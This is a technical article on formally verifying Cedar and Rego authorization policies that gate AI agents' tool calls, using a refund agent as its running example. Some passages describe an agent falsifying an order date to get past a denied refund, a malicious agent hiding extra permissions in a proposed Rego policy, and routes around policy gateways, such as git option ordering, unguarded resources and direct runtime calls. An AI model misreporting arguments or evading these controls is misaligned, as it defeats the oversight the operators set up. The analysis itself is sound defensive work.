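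Next, the compiler translates each policy's conditions. Evaluation can fail, so every translated expression is an option value, which is either "some v", where v is the result, or "none", which stands for an error. An expression that depends on a failed one is also "none". The retailer's original 90-day condition, `context.session.today - context.input.order_day > 90`, becomes:

- none, if the subtraction overflows 64 bits;
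- some true, if it doesn't and the difference is more than 90;
- some false, otherwise.

A policy applies only if its translation equals "some true", and the compiler combines the policies by Cedar's usual rule for permits and forbids.

This treatment of errors and integers lets the analysis find the overflow in the original forbid. The retailer can write a ceiling that permits refunds only when `order_day` is at least `today - 90`. The solver can then set `order_day` to the smallest Long, which turns the forbid's condition into "none", so the forbid doesn't apply and the policies allow the refund. The ceiling doesn't permit this request, so the request is a counterexample. If the translation used unbounded integers, nothing would overflow, and the analysis would wrongly report that the policies obey the rule.

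The last step concerns the hierarchy. In real data, no entity can be its own ancestor, and an ancestor's ancestors are also the entity's ancestors. The uninterpreted functions don't have to satisfy either condition. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No valid hierarchy satisfies this requirement, but an unconstrained solver can define the ancestor function that way and report a false alarm.

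One remedy is to state both conditions for every entity, for example that no team is among its own ancestors. But such statements make the problem undecidable, so the solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

Cedar's compiler avoids this by using the fact that a policy can refer to only a finite number of entities. It has no general loops, so the expressions in its text that stand for an entity, such as `principal` or `Group::"customers"`, are the only ones it can reach. The researchers call this collection the policy's footprint, and the compiler states the hierarchy conditions for those entities alone. In the example with two teams, the footprint is A and B, and the conditions include:

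- A is not among A's ancestors;
- if B is among A's ancestors, then all of B's ancestors are also A's ancestors.

If A is in B and B is in A, the second condition makes A one of its own ancestors, which the first condition forbids. This removes the false alarm without adding a statement about every entity to the formula. The remaining formulas belong to a decidable class, so a correct solver with enough time and memory always reaches an answer.

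### From a solver's answer to a counterexample

When a formula has a solution, the solver returns a model, which assigns a value to each unknown. The model defines the attributes and ancestors of every possible entity. There are infinitely many possible entities because identifiers can be of any length, whereas real Cedar data is finite. The model can also contain impossible relationships outside the footprint, because the hierarchy conditions are limited to the footprint.

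Torlak shows both problems with a learning platform's policy that permits any user to take a course in the category "CS" whose level is "100". The "denies all" analysis finds a solution with a course called "Lean 101". In the solver's model, the category "All" is an ancestor of every category, including itself, but in a valid hierarchy no category can be its own ancestor.

The tool repairs the model first. It keeps the solver's choices for entities in the footprint, which here are the course and the category "CS", and gives every other entity an empty set of ancestors. "All" is outside the footprint, so it is no longer its own ancestor. The repair can't change the policy's result, because evaluating the policy never uses the ancestors of entities outside the footprint.

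The tool then keeps only the entities named in the solver's model, the policy or the request. This set is finite because a solver describes each function as a table with a few listed inputs and a default value for everything else. The result is a small example that a developer can read and run, in which Alice asks to take "Lean 101", a level 100 course that belongs to "CS" and "All".

### What SymCert proves

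Cutler and colleagues introduced the translation in 2024, but they had proved it correct only on paper and had no proved method for extracting counterexamples. Torlak's SymCert, a framework written in Lean, contains the translation, a method for extracting counterexamples, and machine-checked correctness proofs for both.

Two theorems cover the "denies all" analysis, and the other four analyses have corresponding ones. They assume that the solver is correct.

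- **Soundness.** If the analysis reports that the policies deny everything, then they deny every request that conforms to the schema, with any well-formed stored data.
- **Completeness.** If the analysis returns a counterexample, then its request and data are well formed and conform to the schema, and the policies allow the request.

The core of the proof is that translating an expression preserves its meaning. An earlier attempt to prove this directly, in another verification language, took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. SymCert splits the claim into two simpler ones. Let e be an expression, X the unknown inputs and M the solver's model, and write X[M] for the inputs once M has filled in their values:

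1. compile(e, X)[M] = compile(e, X[M])
2. compile(e, x) = evaluate(e, x), if x contains no unknowns

The first equation means that substituting the values before the translation gives the same result as substituting them after. The second means that translating an expression whose inputs are all known gives the same result as running it. Together they show that the formula's value under any model equals Cedar's result on the corresponding inputs. Given both equations, the proof of the full claim is four lines long.

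The complete framework has 2,239 lines of model, which took 158 hours to write, and 21,747 lines of proof, which took 505 hours. A new analysis can reuse most of this work. Torlak wrote all five analyses in under an hour, in 39 lines, and proved them correct in another seven hours. The proofs also exposed subtle bugs, mainly in how the compiler simplifies formulas and passes errors along. Supporting new language features takes longer. Extending SymCert to cover entity tags took four days, and dates and times took eight.

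Torlak timed a demonstration tool on all eight example applications that Cedar's developers have published. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The largest, with 15 policies, needed 448 queries and 7 seconds in total. This is fast enough to check policies after every edit, but the applications are small, and the paper reports no timings for hundreds of policies.

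The tool reported two possible mistakes in each of three applications. They were redundant policies and policies that had no effect because another one covered the same requests. This is some evidence that even expert-written examples contain oversights, though Torlak doesn't report that any of them granted improper access.

### What the proofs assume

SymCert's theorems depend on a solver that nobody has proved correct. The tests used CVC5, a large program, and SymCert's own 566 lines of code for the solving step have no proof either. A wrong report that no counterexample exists matters more than a wrong counterexample, because a developer can check a counterexample by running the Cedar engine on it but has no such check for the report.

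The stored data must also be well formed, meaning every entity mentioned in the policies, the request or the data must be in the data. Torlak explains that without this assumption, missing entities could violate nearly every interesting property. In practice, a gateway may leave one out. Suppose Ana's record refers to a payment account, and a forbid blocks refunds when `principal.account.frozen` is true. The analysis can prove that no customer with a frozen account gets a refund. But if the gateway sends Ana's record and not her account's, the condition produces an error, the engine ignores the forbid, and Ana can get a refund despite the proof.

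AWS's analysis service runs its developers' Rust translation of SymCert and the five analyses, not the verified Lean code. The developers test the translation against the original every day, but as with the Rust engine, nobody has proved it correct. AWS therefore overstates what the proofs show when it says they make analysis results match production behaviour exactly.

Finally, completeness guarantees that a counterexample fits the schema, but the retailer's systems might never produce it. The rewritten 90-day forbid still has a counterexample because it computes `today - 90`. If `today` is the smallest Long, the subtraction overflows and the engine ignores the forbid. The schema allows this value, but the gateway will never send a date from quadrillions of years ago. The author can exclude such dates by adding a permit to the ceiling for any request in which `today` is negative. The solver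 then reports that the policies obey the rule for every date the gateway could send. The exclusion is safe as long as the gateway's clock is right.

### Zelkova and AWS's older policy language

AWS had been doing this kind of analysis for years before Cedar. Its cloud customers control access to storage, databases and other services with a language called IAM (Identity and Access Management). In 2018, Backes and colleagues described Zelkova, a tool that translates IAM policies into formulas and checks whether one policy permits more than another. By then it was handling many millions of queries a day, 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. Torlak says it now handles a billion a day.

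One example is a policy for a university course that lets everyone read the course's files, except that students can't read the exam answers. Comparing it with a stricter policy in Zelkova shows that people outside the university can read both the exam and the answers, because "everyone" includes them.

Zelkova's translation is sound, but according to Torlak it isn't complete, so some of the violations it reports may not be real. Some questions are also very hard to answer because IAM policies match names against patterns with wildcards. Two leading solvers failed to determine whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where `*` stands for any characters. AWS built an additional solver for such patterns and runs several solvers in parallel, taking the first answer. If they all run out of time, or the policy uses a feature that Zelkova doesn't support, Zelkova returns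 "unknown". When a check failed, the 2018 version didn't give users a concrete request to show why.

Nobody has verified Zelkova's translation in a proof assistant, though Torlak believes SymCert's method would work for it. For a company that only wants to know whether a policy stays under a ceiling, a "yes" means the same thing from either tool, but Cedar's has stronger evidence behind it.

IAM is further complicated because several kinds of policy can affect one request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role in one account that tries to read files in another. The policy on the files grants access to the first account as a whole but doesn't name the role. A separate policy in the first account gives the role access. AWS allows the request because the first account can pass its access on to the role. When Zelkova analyzes only the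 policy on the files, it finds no permission for the role. Analyzing the two policies separately and combining the results with a simple "and" or "or" doesn't solve the problem, because neither gives the right answer in every case.

The new tool models how permissions pass from accounts to roles, and it agreed with AWS's real engine on all of the roughly 1,500 test cases. The tests varied how policies combine and relied on Zelkova for the meaning of each policy. Cedar doesn't have this particular problem, since its engine evaluates all policies together using one short rule. A company whose agent also holds AWS credentials would still need to analyze its IAM policies separately.

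### Counting permitted requests

The comparisons so far show that one policy set permits more than another, but not how much more. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) measured the difference by counting the solutions to the formulas. In their simplified model of the permissions behind a data breach at the bank Capital One, a role could read every storage container. Restricting it to one container would have removed its access to about 2.5 × 10³⁶ possible resources, assuming names of at most 20 characters. The count depends heavily on that limit because longer names allow many more combinations. It also covers all possible names unless the user lists the ones that exist.

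Counts can still help rank changes. In December 2021, AWS accidentally gave its automated support systems permission to read customers' stored files. Eiers and colleagues found that removing the file-reading action reduced the number of permitted requests by about a fifth, while removing a different action left the count almost unchanged. The file-reading action had the larger effect because it applied to more possible names, and the count did not measure how sensitive the files were.

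Counting can also help decide whether access is broad enough to be public, by distinguishing a policy that admits a few trusted network addresses from one that admits most of the internet. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) applies counting to this problem for Zelkova.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) compared 546 automatically altered AWS policies with their originals. The altered version was more permissive in 55.3% of cases and less permissive in 8.8%. The remaining pairs were equivalent, incomparable or took too long to solve. Because the changes were automated, the figures don't show how often people accidentally make a policy more permissive.

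A raw count of permitted amounts would be misleading for the retailer's cap. The condition `context.input.amount < 500` is true of 2⁶³ + 500 Longs, almost all of them negative. Raising the cap to 1,000 adds only 500 more, although it doubles the largest refund an agent can make. The negative values do reveal a gap in the policy, which would permit a refund of minus $300. If the retailer also requires the amount to be positive, raising the cap increases the count from 499 to 999, which reflects the effect on the business much better.

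## Rego and Open Policy Agent: more expressive rules, fewer proofs

A solver can prove a lot about Cedar policies because Cedar omits many language features. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), omits far fewer. OPA is a general-purpose policy engine that companies use to check network traffic, server configurations, deployment plans and users' requests. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), OPA is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Graduated is the foundation's highest level, and Cedar is at the lowest.

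### The refund limits in Rego

OPA evaluates rules against two documents in JSON, a common text format for nested data. The `input` document describes the request, and the `data` document contains facts that the company has stored. When Ana asks for $120 back on day 20,700, the retailer's gateway might send this input:

```
{
  "customer": "ana",
  "tool": "process_refund",
  "args": {"amount": 120, "order_day": 20670},
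  "today": 20700
}
```

If `data.groups.customers` lists the retailer's customers, a policy with both limits could look like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "process_refund"
  input.customer in data.groups.customers
  input.args.amount < 500
  not too_old
}

too_old if input.today - input.args.order_day > 90
```

According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego was inspired by Datalog, a query language in which rules derive new facts from existing ones. A rule gives its name a value, normally `true`, if every line of its body is true. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so a second `allow` rule could only add permissions. If no rule for a name succeeds, the name is undefined, meaning it has no value. The `default` line makes `allow` false in that case.

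For Ana's request, the first three lines of `allow` are true. The order is 30 days old, so the body of `too_old` fails and `too_old` is undefined. Rego's `not` treats undefined like false, so `not too_old` is true and OPA returns true. If Ana asks for $650 instead, the third line fails, the default applies and OPA returns false.

### Missing and misspelt fields

In Rego, an expression that refers to an undefined value is usually undefined itself. If the model leaves out `order_day`, the subtraction is undefined, so `too_old` is also undefined and the refund goes through without a date check. A date written as text has the same effect, because OPA by default treats runtime errors in built-in functions, including arithmetic, as undefined. The retailer's first Cedar policy had the same weakness, since the Cedar engine ignores a forbid rule whose evaluation fails.

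The remedy is similar too. The author deletes `too_old` and replaces the last line of `allow` with a test that only a valid, recent date can pass:

```
input.today - input.args.order_day <= 90
```

| Ana's $120 request on day 20,700 | With `not too_old` | With the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Order from day 20,670 | allow | allow |
| Order from day 20,500 | deny | deny |
| No order date | allow | deny |
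| Order date written as text | allow | deny |

The effect of a misspelling in the policy also depends on where it is. If the author mistypes `order_day` in the new line, every refund fails and customers soon complain. The same mistake in `too_old` silently turns off the 90-day rule. Open Policy Agent's documentation gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. A rule meant to report software images from untrusted sources checks a field called `kinds` instead of `kind`. Two images come from untrusted sources, but OPA returns an empty list, just as it would if there were no violations.

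Cedar's language definition also specifies what happens when no rule applies and when rules disagree, whereas a Rego author has to handle both cases in each policy. If no rule applies and the author has forgotten the `default` line, OPA returns a response with no result, and the gateway's code determines whether the call runs. Rego has no forbid that overrides every permit. If one rule sets `decision` to "allow" and another sets it to "deny" for the same request, OPA returns an error.

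### Rules over stored records

In return, Rego can express rules that Cedar can't. Suppose the retailer loads its order records into `data.orders`. The policy can then look up the order that the agent wants to refund:

```
order_ok if {
  some order in data.orders
  order.id == input.args.order_id
  order.customer == input.customer
  input.today - order.day <= 90
}
```

OPA joins the request to the table of orders by searching for an order that satisfies all three conditions. The rule also confirms that the order is Ana's and takes the date from the retailer's records instead of from the model. A Cedar policy could test the same facts only if the gateway found the order first and attached it to the request.

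Rego can also count, so it can apply the limit of three refunds a day that Cedar can't. The policy builds a list of the day's refunds with a comprehension, an expression that collects every item meeting some conditions:

```
refunds_today := [r |
  some r in data.refunds
  r.customer == input.customer
  r.day == input.today
]

under_daily_limit if count(refunds_today) < 3
```

Another system still has to record each refund before the next request arrives. If `data.refunds` is missing, the comprehension produces an empty list, the count is zero and every customer appears to be under the limit.

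This expressiveness also makes new mistakes possible. A Rego condition containing a variable normally holds if at least one value satisfies it. The documentation warns about a rule meant to confirm that no application is named "bitcoin-miner". The rule succeeds if any application has a different name, even if another is named "bitcoin-miner". The correct version uses the keyword `every`, which tests a condition on each item in a collection.

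### Why guaranteed termination isn't enough for proofs

Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that evaluation of a Rego policy should always terminate, so the language has no `while` loops and no recursion. The compiler rejects a rule that depends on itself, directly or through other rules. It also rejects the expression `data[input.path]`, because a request could make that path lead back to the policy's own rules.

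This ban helps with analysis because a tool can replace each rule's name with its definition without looping forever. But it is easy to overstate what the ban guarantees. Snyk, a security company, calls Rego decidable because evaluating a policy always produces a result. Each evaluation covers only one request, while a property such as "no permitted refund is $500 or more" covers infinitely many. A standard argument from the theory of computation shows the difference.

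No tool can decide for every Rego policy whether it denies all requests. For any computer program, it is possible to write a Rego policy that allows a request if and only if `input.log` is a complete record of that program running until it stops. The policy uses `every` to check that the first entry is the program's starting state, each later entry follows from the one before, and the last is a state in which the program has stopped. This check always ends because the log is finite. The policy allows at least one request exactly when the program eventually stops, so a tool that could decide whether each Rego policy denies everything could also decide whether each program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide that for every program.

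Comparing two policies is at least as hard as checking whether one policy denies everything, because that check is a comparison with an empty policy, which permits nothing. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also describes comparing two Rego policies as undecidable in general.

Refund policies don't need to check the logs of arbitrary programs. The retailer's first Rego policy uses only comparisons, one subtraction and a membership test, all of which solvers handle well. A tool could therefore analyze a restricted part of Rego, and how much that part could include depends on several features.

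Types are an immediate problem because Rego accepts any JSON. Without further information, a formula has to allow for an amount that is text, a list or missing, whereas Cedar's compiler gets the amount's type, a 64-bit integer, from the schema.

Collections are harder to translate. A Cedar policy can reach only a finite number of entities, but `order_ok` can read any order in a table of unknown length. A translation would have to either include statements about every order, which can leave a solver running indefinitely, or cover only tables up to a fixed size.

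Rego also has many built-in functions for text. Styra's *Rego's Regular Expression Built-ins* describes the pattern-matching functions as following RE2, a standard that avoids very slow searches. Single evaluations are therefore fast, but AWS's difficulties with wildcards in Zelkova show that comparing two patterns can still be too hard for a solver. Other built-in functions check the cryptographic signature on a login token. An analysis would probably have to assume that these checks could return any result, so it might report attacks that require a forged signature.

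A Rego decision can depend on more than the request and the stored data, because built-in functions let a policy read the clock and fetch a web page with `http.send` during evaluation. A proof would have to hold for every time and every response the remote server might give.

A failed request can also change the decision. Suppose the retailer adds a rule `flagged`, which is true if a fraud-checking service reports a problem with the customer, and adds `not flagged` to `allow`. According to Open Policy Agent's *HTTP*, an error in `http.send` produces an undefined result by default. If the service goes down, `flagged` is undefined, so `not flagged` is true and every customer passes the fraud check. A strict setting makes such errors stop the evaluation, but it isn't available when OPA compiles a policy to WebAssembly, a format that lets an application run the policy inside its own process.

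Finally, a Rego decision can be any JSON document, such as a list of error messages or an object with a reason attached. The set of permitted requests is therefore undefined until someone specifies how the gateway interprets each possible result. The same policy can permit different requests behind two gateways if only one of them runs the call when the result is undefined.

### Checks that exist today

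Rego authors have good tools for finding mistakes. The most useful one for misspellings is optional schema checking. An author can give OPA a schema for the input or the stored data, and the compiler reports references to fields that the schema doesn't contain. In the Kubernetes example, it rejects `kinds` and suggests `kind`.

These checks are weaker than Cedar's validator. OPA's type system is gradual, so the compiler checks the types it knows and leaves the rest until evaluation. It doesn't support some common features of JSON schemas, including lists of permitted values. If an author attaches schemas to particular rules, the other rules don't get these checks. Nothing in the documentation requires a policy to test for an optional field before using it, so the problem with missing dates would remain. OPA also doesn't validate requests against these schemas, so the gateway has to check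 that the model wrote a number where the policy expects one.

The linter Regal checks Rego policies for common errors and poor style. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four kinds of error that can remain in a policy that compiles and passes linting. The policy may lack a working deny rule, drop a condition, apply to everyone in a role when the author meant one person, or omit the default.

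To catch such errors, authors write tests in Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* shows how a test can replace the request, the stored data or a built-in function with made-up values, so the retailer can test the fraud check without contacting the real service. The `opa test` command can also report coverage, meaning which lines of the policy the tests evaluated.

Full coverage can still miss errors, though. Two tests, one for an allowed refund on a recent order and one for a denied refund on an old order, evaluate every line of both rules in the retailer's first Rego policy. Both tests pass, and neither reveals that a request with a missing date gets through. A test for a denial can also pass for the wrong reason. `not refunds.allow` succeeds when the limit works, but also when a typing error makes the policy deny everything.

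Another technique, partial evaluation, comes closer to reasoning about many requests at once. OPA can evaluate a policy with some of the input marked as unknown and return the conditions that remain. With Ana's identity and the dates filled in, the refund policy reduces to `input.args.amount < 500`. Partial evaluation is mainly used to turn policies into database filters, so that a query returns only the rows a user may see. Styra's *Data Filters Testing* explains that Enterprise OPA, a commercial version, first checks whether the policy is written in the part of Rego it can convert to a filter. The output is a simpler condition, not a proof, so someone would still have to read it or pass it to a solver to find out whether it ever permits more than the company's rules allow.

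Rego appears to have no published formal semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of what every policy does, and no solver-based analysis like Cedar's. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) lists OPA among the systems whose users have to trust the program that enforces the rules. Its own approach generates enforcement code in C from a specification, together with a machine-checked proof that the code matches the specification. By the paper's standard, Cedar's randomly tested Rust engine also requires some trust.

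Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced the closest precedent for a Rego analysis, a solver-based verifier for another dynamic language, the Common Expression Language (CEL). The verifier searches for violations up to a depth that the user sets, so it can't rule out violations beyond that depth. If a result depends on a function that the verifier has no translation for, it reports the result as inconclusive. Google guarantees that every violation the tool reports is real, which makes it complete in the sense used for Cedar. A similar tool for Rego could find mistakes that hand-written tests miss.

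Because Rego has no formal definition, different engines can also give different results for the same policy. *regorus 0.9.1*, an engine written in Rust, describes itself as mostly compliant with OPA 1.2.0. Microsoft's *rego-cpp 0.3.9* passes OPA's own test suite but lacks some built-in functions, and Microsoft calls it experimental. In *newton-regorus 0.2.0*, a modified version of the Rust engine, `http.send` always returns undefined. The retailer's fraud check would pass every customer on that engine, and `opa test` wouldn't reveal the problem because it runs tests on OPA's engine.

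It is unclear how often mistakes of this kind reach production. *RegoMender* (2026) collected fixes for real defects from 2,847 GitHub repositories with Rego policies. According to the paper, developers still repair most policies by hand or with improvised help from a language model, rerunning `opa check` and `opa test` after each attempt.

### Rego policies for agents

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a package that passes an agent's tool calls to OPA. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes three main decisions a policy can make: allow a call, deny it, or pause the agent until a person approves. The retailer could use the third to send refunds above $200 to a supervisor. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so a gateway using it would need a second query or extra code to pause for approval.

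The package fails closed when OPA breaks down, so the SDK denies the call if, for example, the OPA server is unreachable. But if OPA works normally and no rule matches, the SDK runs the call unless the policy has a default that denies it. An undefined condition counts as no match rather than an error, so a misspelt field in a deny rule can let calls through.

The documentation's sample policy shows how this can go wrong. It is meant to stop an agent from publishing code with `git push`, and it denies a call to the `git` tool if the first argument is "push". Git also accepts options before the command, as in `git -C . push`. The first argument is then `-C`, so no rule matches, and the SDK lets the agent publish its code because the sample allows calls by default. Changing the default to deny would fix this. A solver-based tool could find the flaw automatically by looking for a permitted request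 that contains "push" anywhere in its arguments.

AI SDK recommends running a new policy in shadow mode first, where the package evaluates every call and logs the decision but doesn't enforce it. Developers then review the calls that the policy would have blocked or sent for approval. This review is a good way to find rules that are too strict, but it is much less likely to reveal rules that are too loose because it leaves out the calls that the policy allows.

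Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit accepts both Rego and Cedar. In Microsoft's tests, the toolkit evaluated typical rules in less than a millisecond per call, so agent developers have little reason to choose between the two languages based on speed.

Liu and colleagues, engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, make more ambitious use of Rego in a June 2026 draft that extends the token standard OAuth. An agent writes a Rego policy describing the limits of its task and sends it to an authorization server. If the server approves the policy, it adds the policy to the agent's token. Each service the agent contacts then evaluates the policy before carrying out an action. An agent shopping for a laptop might propose a policy that lets it search for products and fill a cart but not pay.

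This design requires the authorization server to decide whether the proposed policy stays within what the agent may do, which is difficult to determine in Rego. Since no general method exists, the draft has the agent also submit a plain list of actions and locations, which the server checks against the agent's registered permissions. The policy might still permit more than the list shows, and the draft warns that a malicious agent could hide extra permissions in a policy that looks strict, for example by using `not`. The draft leaves the service to make sure that each action stays within what the server approved. If the agent proposed Cedar policies instead, the server could run the "implies" analysis against a ceiling and get a definite answer.

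The draft is at an early stage and expires on 11 December 2026 unless it is renewed. It also contains at least one error about Rego. It warns that the language supports recursive rules, but OPA's compiler rejects them.

### When Rego is the better choice

One argument for Rego is that it works with tools that companies already use. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose it partly because it works with Kubernetes, the network proxy Envoy, the infrastructure tool Terraform and Linux's login system. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026) describes how one engine can apply the same kind of rule in several places, from automated build pipelines to running services. A team that writes and tests Rego every day may make fewer mistakes in it than in a new language, even if a solver could prove more about policies written in the new one.

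Some rules also need the richer data available to Rego. If the retailer's main worry is that the model invents order dates, looking up the real order prevents more harm than proving something about the dates the model supplied. A Cedar gateway can get the same protection by fetching the order first, but this takes extra code outside the policy, and analyzing the policy doesn't check that code.

For a ten-line policy, careful reading and good tests may be enough. The advantage of analysis grows as more people add rules, because mistakes then come from combinations of rules that no single author has read. This argument rests on how the languages work, since none of these studies compares how often Cedar and Rego policies fail in practice.

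A company can also combine the two. Suppose the retailer's gateway runs a refund only if both a Cedar policy and a Rego policy allow it. Any ceiling that a solver has proved for the Cedar policy still holds, whatever the Rego policy contains, because the Rego policy can only remove requests that Cedar permits. But a proof that Cedar always permits a request doesn't apply to the combined system. Even if Cedar always permits refunds below $20, the Rego policy might deny them.

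## Whether the engine sees every call, and sees it correctly

Whichever language the retailer chooses, its policies can only stop calls that reach the engine. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every relevant call reach the engine. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy boundary that the data company Redpanda developed for agents. The paper treats complete mediation as an assumption. No solver can establish it by analyzing policies, because it depends on how a company has connected its systems. Even with complete mediation, the engine can still make a wrong decision if the request misdescribes the call.

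### The path of a call through AgentCore Gateway

A call passes through several steps between the model and the tool. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, follows the calls of an insurance company's agent through AWS's gateway:

1. The gateway checks the user's login token.
2. A request interceptor runs, if the company has set one up. This is the company's own code, which can fetch data, exchange credentials and rewrite the call.
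3. The policy engine evaluates the rewritten call.
4. If the engine allows it, the gateway sends the rewritten call to the tool.
5. A response interceptor can remove or mask parts of the result before the agent receives it.

The engine and the refund tool therefore receive the same arguments, so the engine checks the same amount the tool pays. But neither receives the model's original call if an interceptor has changed it. According to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, the interceptor can replace the whole body of a request, or return its own response, which the gateway passes straight back. It also runs before any policy, so if its code writes to a database or calls a payment service, no policy has approved that action.

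### Routes around the gateway

Some traffic passes through the gateway without a policy check. MCP servers can offer prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (data for the agent to read) as well as tools. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, policies apply only to tools, and the gateway always allows requests for prompts and resources. If the retailer published its customer list as a resource, no Cedar policy on the gateway could stop an agent from reading it. Redpanda's released prototype has a similar limit, since Millstone and colleagues leave resource, prompt and streamed traffic to separate controls.

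Other traffic never reaches the gateway. Akto, a security company whose product inspects AgentCore traffic, describes a setup in which a gateway stands in front of the agent. Anyone with permission to invoke the agent's runtime directly can bypass that gateway, unless the runtime accepts calls only from the gateway's role. Similarly, an agent that holds its own key to the refund service can call the service without going through a gateway. The retailer can prevent this by giving the key only to the gateway, as Redpanda's design does with backend credentials.

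### Why hiding a tool isn't enough

When an agent requests a list of tools from AgentCore, the gateway leaves out those that the current policies would always deny. It uses partial evaluation, the technique that OPA uses to simplify Rego policies. At this point the user's identity is available, but the arguments of any call are not. For Ana, the refund permit reduces to the condition that the amount is less than 500. Some amounts meet this condition, so the refund tool appears in the list. For a user outside the customers group, no amount can satisfy the permit, so the tool doesn't appear.

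The engine may still deny a particular call to a listed tool. Ana's agent can see the refund tool, but the engine will deny a refund of $650.

A model can still try to call a tool that has been filtered out of its list, because a tool call is only text and the model could find the tool's name in documentation, an old conversation or an attacker's email. AWS therefore goes too far when it argues that filtering eliminates a whole class of risk on the grounds that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. As Millstone and colleagues point out, a tool that remains callable still needs a check when someone calls it. AgentCore makes this check by evaluating every tool call separately with its full arguments. A shorter list is still useful because it gives the model fewer chances to pick the wrong tool.

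### Log-only mode and failing closed

A company can attach a policy engine to AgentCore Gateway in enforcing mode, where the gateway blocks the calls that the engine denies, or in log-only mode, where it records each decision but blocks nothing. AWS recommends starting in log-only mode to see how new policies would affect real traffic. Every proof about the policies still holds in that mode, but a $5,000 refund that the policies deny would go through.

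Log-only mode can also hide a broken setup. According to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*, the gateway needs permission to retrieve the engine's configuration. Without it, policy checks fail silently in log-only mode, and the problem appears only when someone switches to enforcing mode. A log with no denials is therefore weak evidence that the policies would allow normal traffic.

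In enforcing mode, a gateway without the required permissions fails closed, meaning that it denies every tool call, including those that a policy permits. A system that fails open would let the calls through. MuleSoft's gateway can send prompts and responses to Amazon's content classifiers. By default, it rejects a request if the classifier fails or takes too long, but customers can choose a setting called "Fail Open" that lets the traffic through unchecked. The trade-off is that when the gateway fails closed, a classifier outage also stops the service that depends on it.

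### Where attributes come from

A proof that the policies never permit a refund of $500 or more covers every amount, customer and date that the schema allows. But it provides no evidence that the value in a particular request is true. That depends on where the value came from:

| Origin | Example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated claim | Customer tier in a login token | The identity provider's records are wrong or out of date |
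| Stored data | Order date in the retailer's database | Someone entered it wrongly, or an agent with write access changed it |
| Argument chosen by the model | Order date in a tool call | The model misread or invented it, or an attacker supplied it |
| Classifier score | Score for prompt injection in a text | The classifier made a mistake, or an attacker found wording that scores low |

Authenticated claims are the strongest of the four against a misled model. The identity provider signs the login token, so the model can't promote Ana to Platinum. However, a signed claim can be out of date. If the retailer downgraded Ana an hour ago, a token issued before then may still list her as Platinum.

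The type of login also affects what a policy can test. A gateway that uses OAuth tokens can give policies the user's name, role and other claims. With IAM credentials, AWS provides only the caller's identifier. If a single agent serves every customer under one IAM role, all their calls carry the same identifier, so policies can't distinguish one customer from another. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists failing to pass on users' identities as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

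Some arguments chosen by the model are instructions, such as the refund amount, which the tool carries out as written. Others are reports about the world, such as the order date, and can be false. AWS notes that in its bulk-discount policy, the customer's tier comes from the token, while the order quantity and product types come from the model, and that the policy rejects arguments outside the allowed values. This blocks a call that lists a limited-edition product. But if the tool applies discounts to existing orders, a model that leaves the product off the list still gets the discount.

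### A correct policy and a wrong refund

AWS publishes a policy that forbids late refunds with this condition:

```
context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
```

The condition tests whether the order date plus 90 days is earlier than the current time. The model writes `orderDate`, because `context.input` holds the tool's arguments. The current time comes from the service, according to AWS's *時間型政策支援*, the Chinese edition of its page on time-based policies, but AWS's page on schema constraints contradicts this by listing the tool's arguments as the only context available. If the service does supply the current time, the retailer doesn't have to rely on the model for it.

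Suppose today is 4 September 2026 and Ana wants a $450 refund on an order from 16 February. With the true date, the 90 days end on 17 May, so the engine denies the refund. If the model instead enters 25 August as the order date, the 90 days end on 23 November. The forbid rule then doesn't apply, and because the amount is below $500, the engine allows the refund.

The policy worked exactly as written. Let n be today's date, c the order date in the call, and t the true order date. A solver can prove the first of these statements, but the retailer needs the second:

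- Proved: if the engine allows the refund, then n ≤ c + 90.
- Needed: if the engine allows the refund, then n ≤ t + 90.

The second follows from the first if c ≤ t, that is, if the date in the call is never later than the true one. An error that makes an order look older can only lead the policy to deny a valid refund, but one that makes it look newer can lead the policy to allow a refund it should block. The policy can't test whether c ≤ t because t isn't in the request. AWS writes that its policy will deny any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date, but that is guaranteed only if the model supplies the true date or an earlier one.

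This example is an inference from the published policy, and AWS doesn't report that such a refund has happened. Even without an attacker, an agent trying hard to help a customer might change the date after a denial. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes a test in which AgentCore's error message included the name of the policy that had blocked the request. A name like "RefundsWithin90Days" would suggest to the agent which argument to change. Redpanda's boundary avoids this problem by returning only a generic failure to the agent.

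### Taking the date from a trusted record

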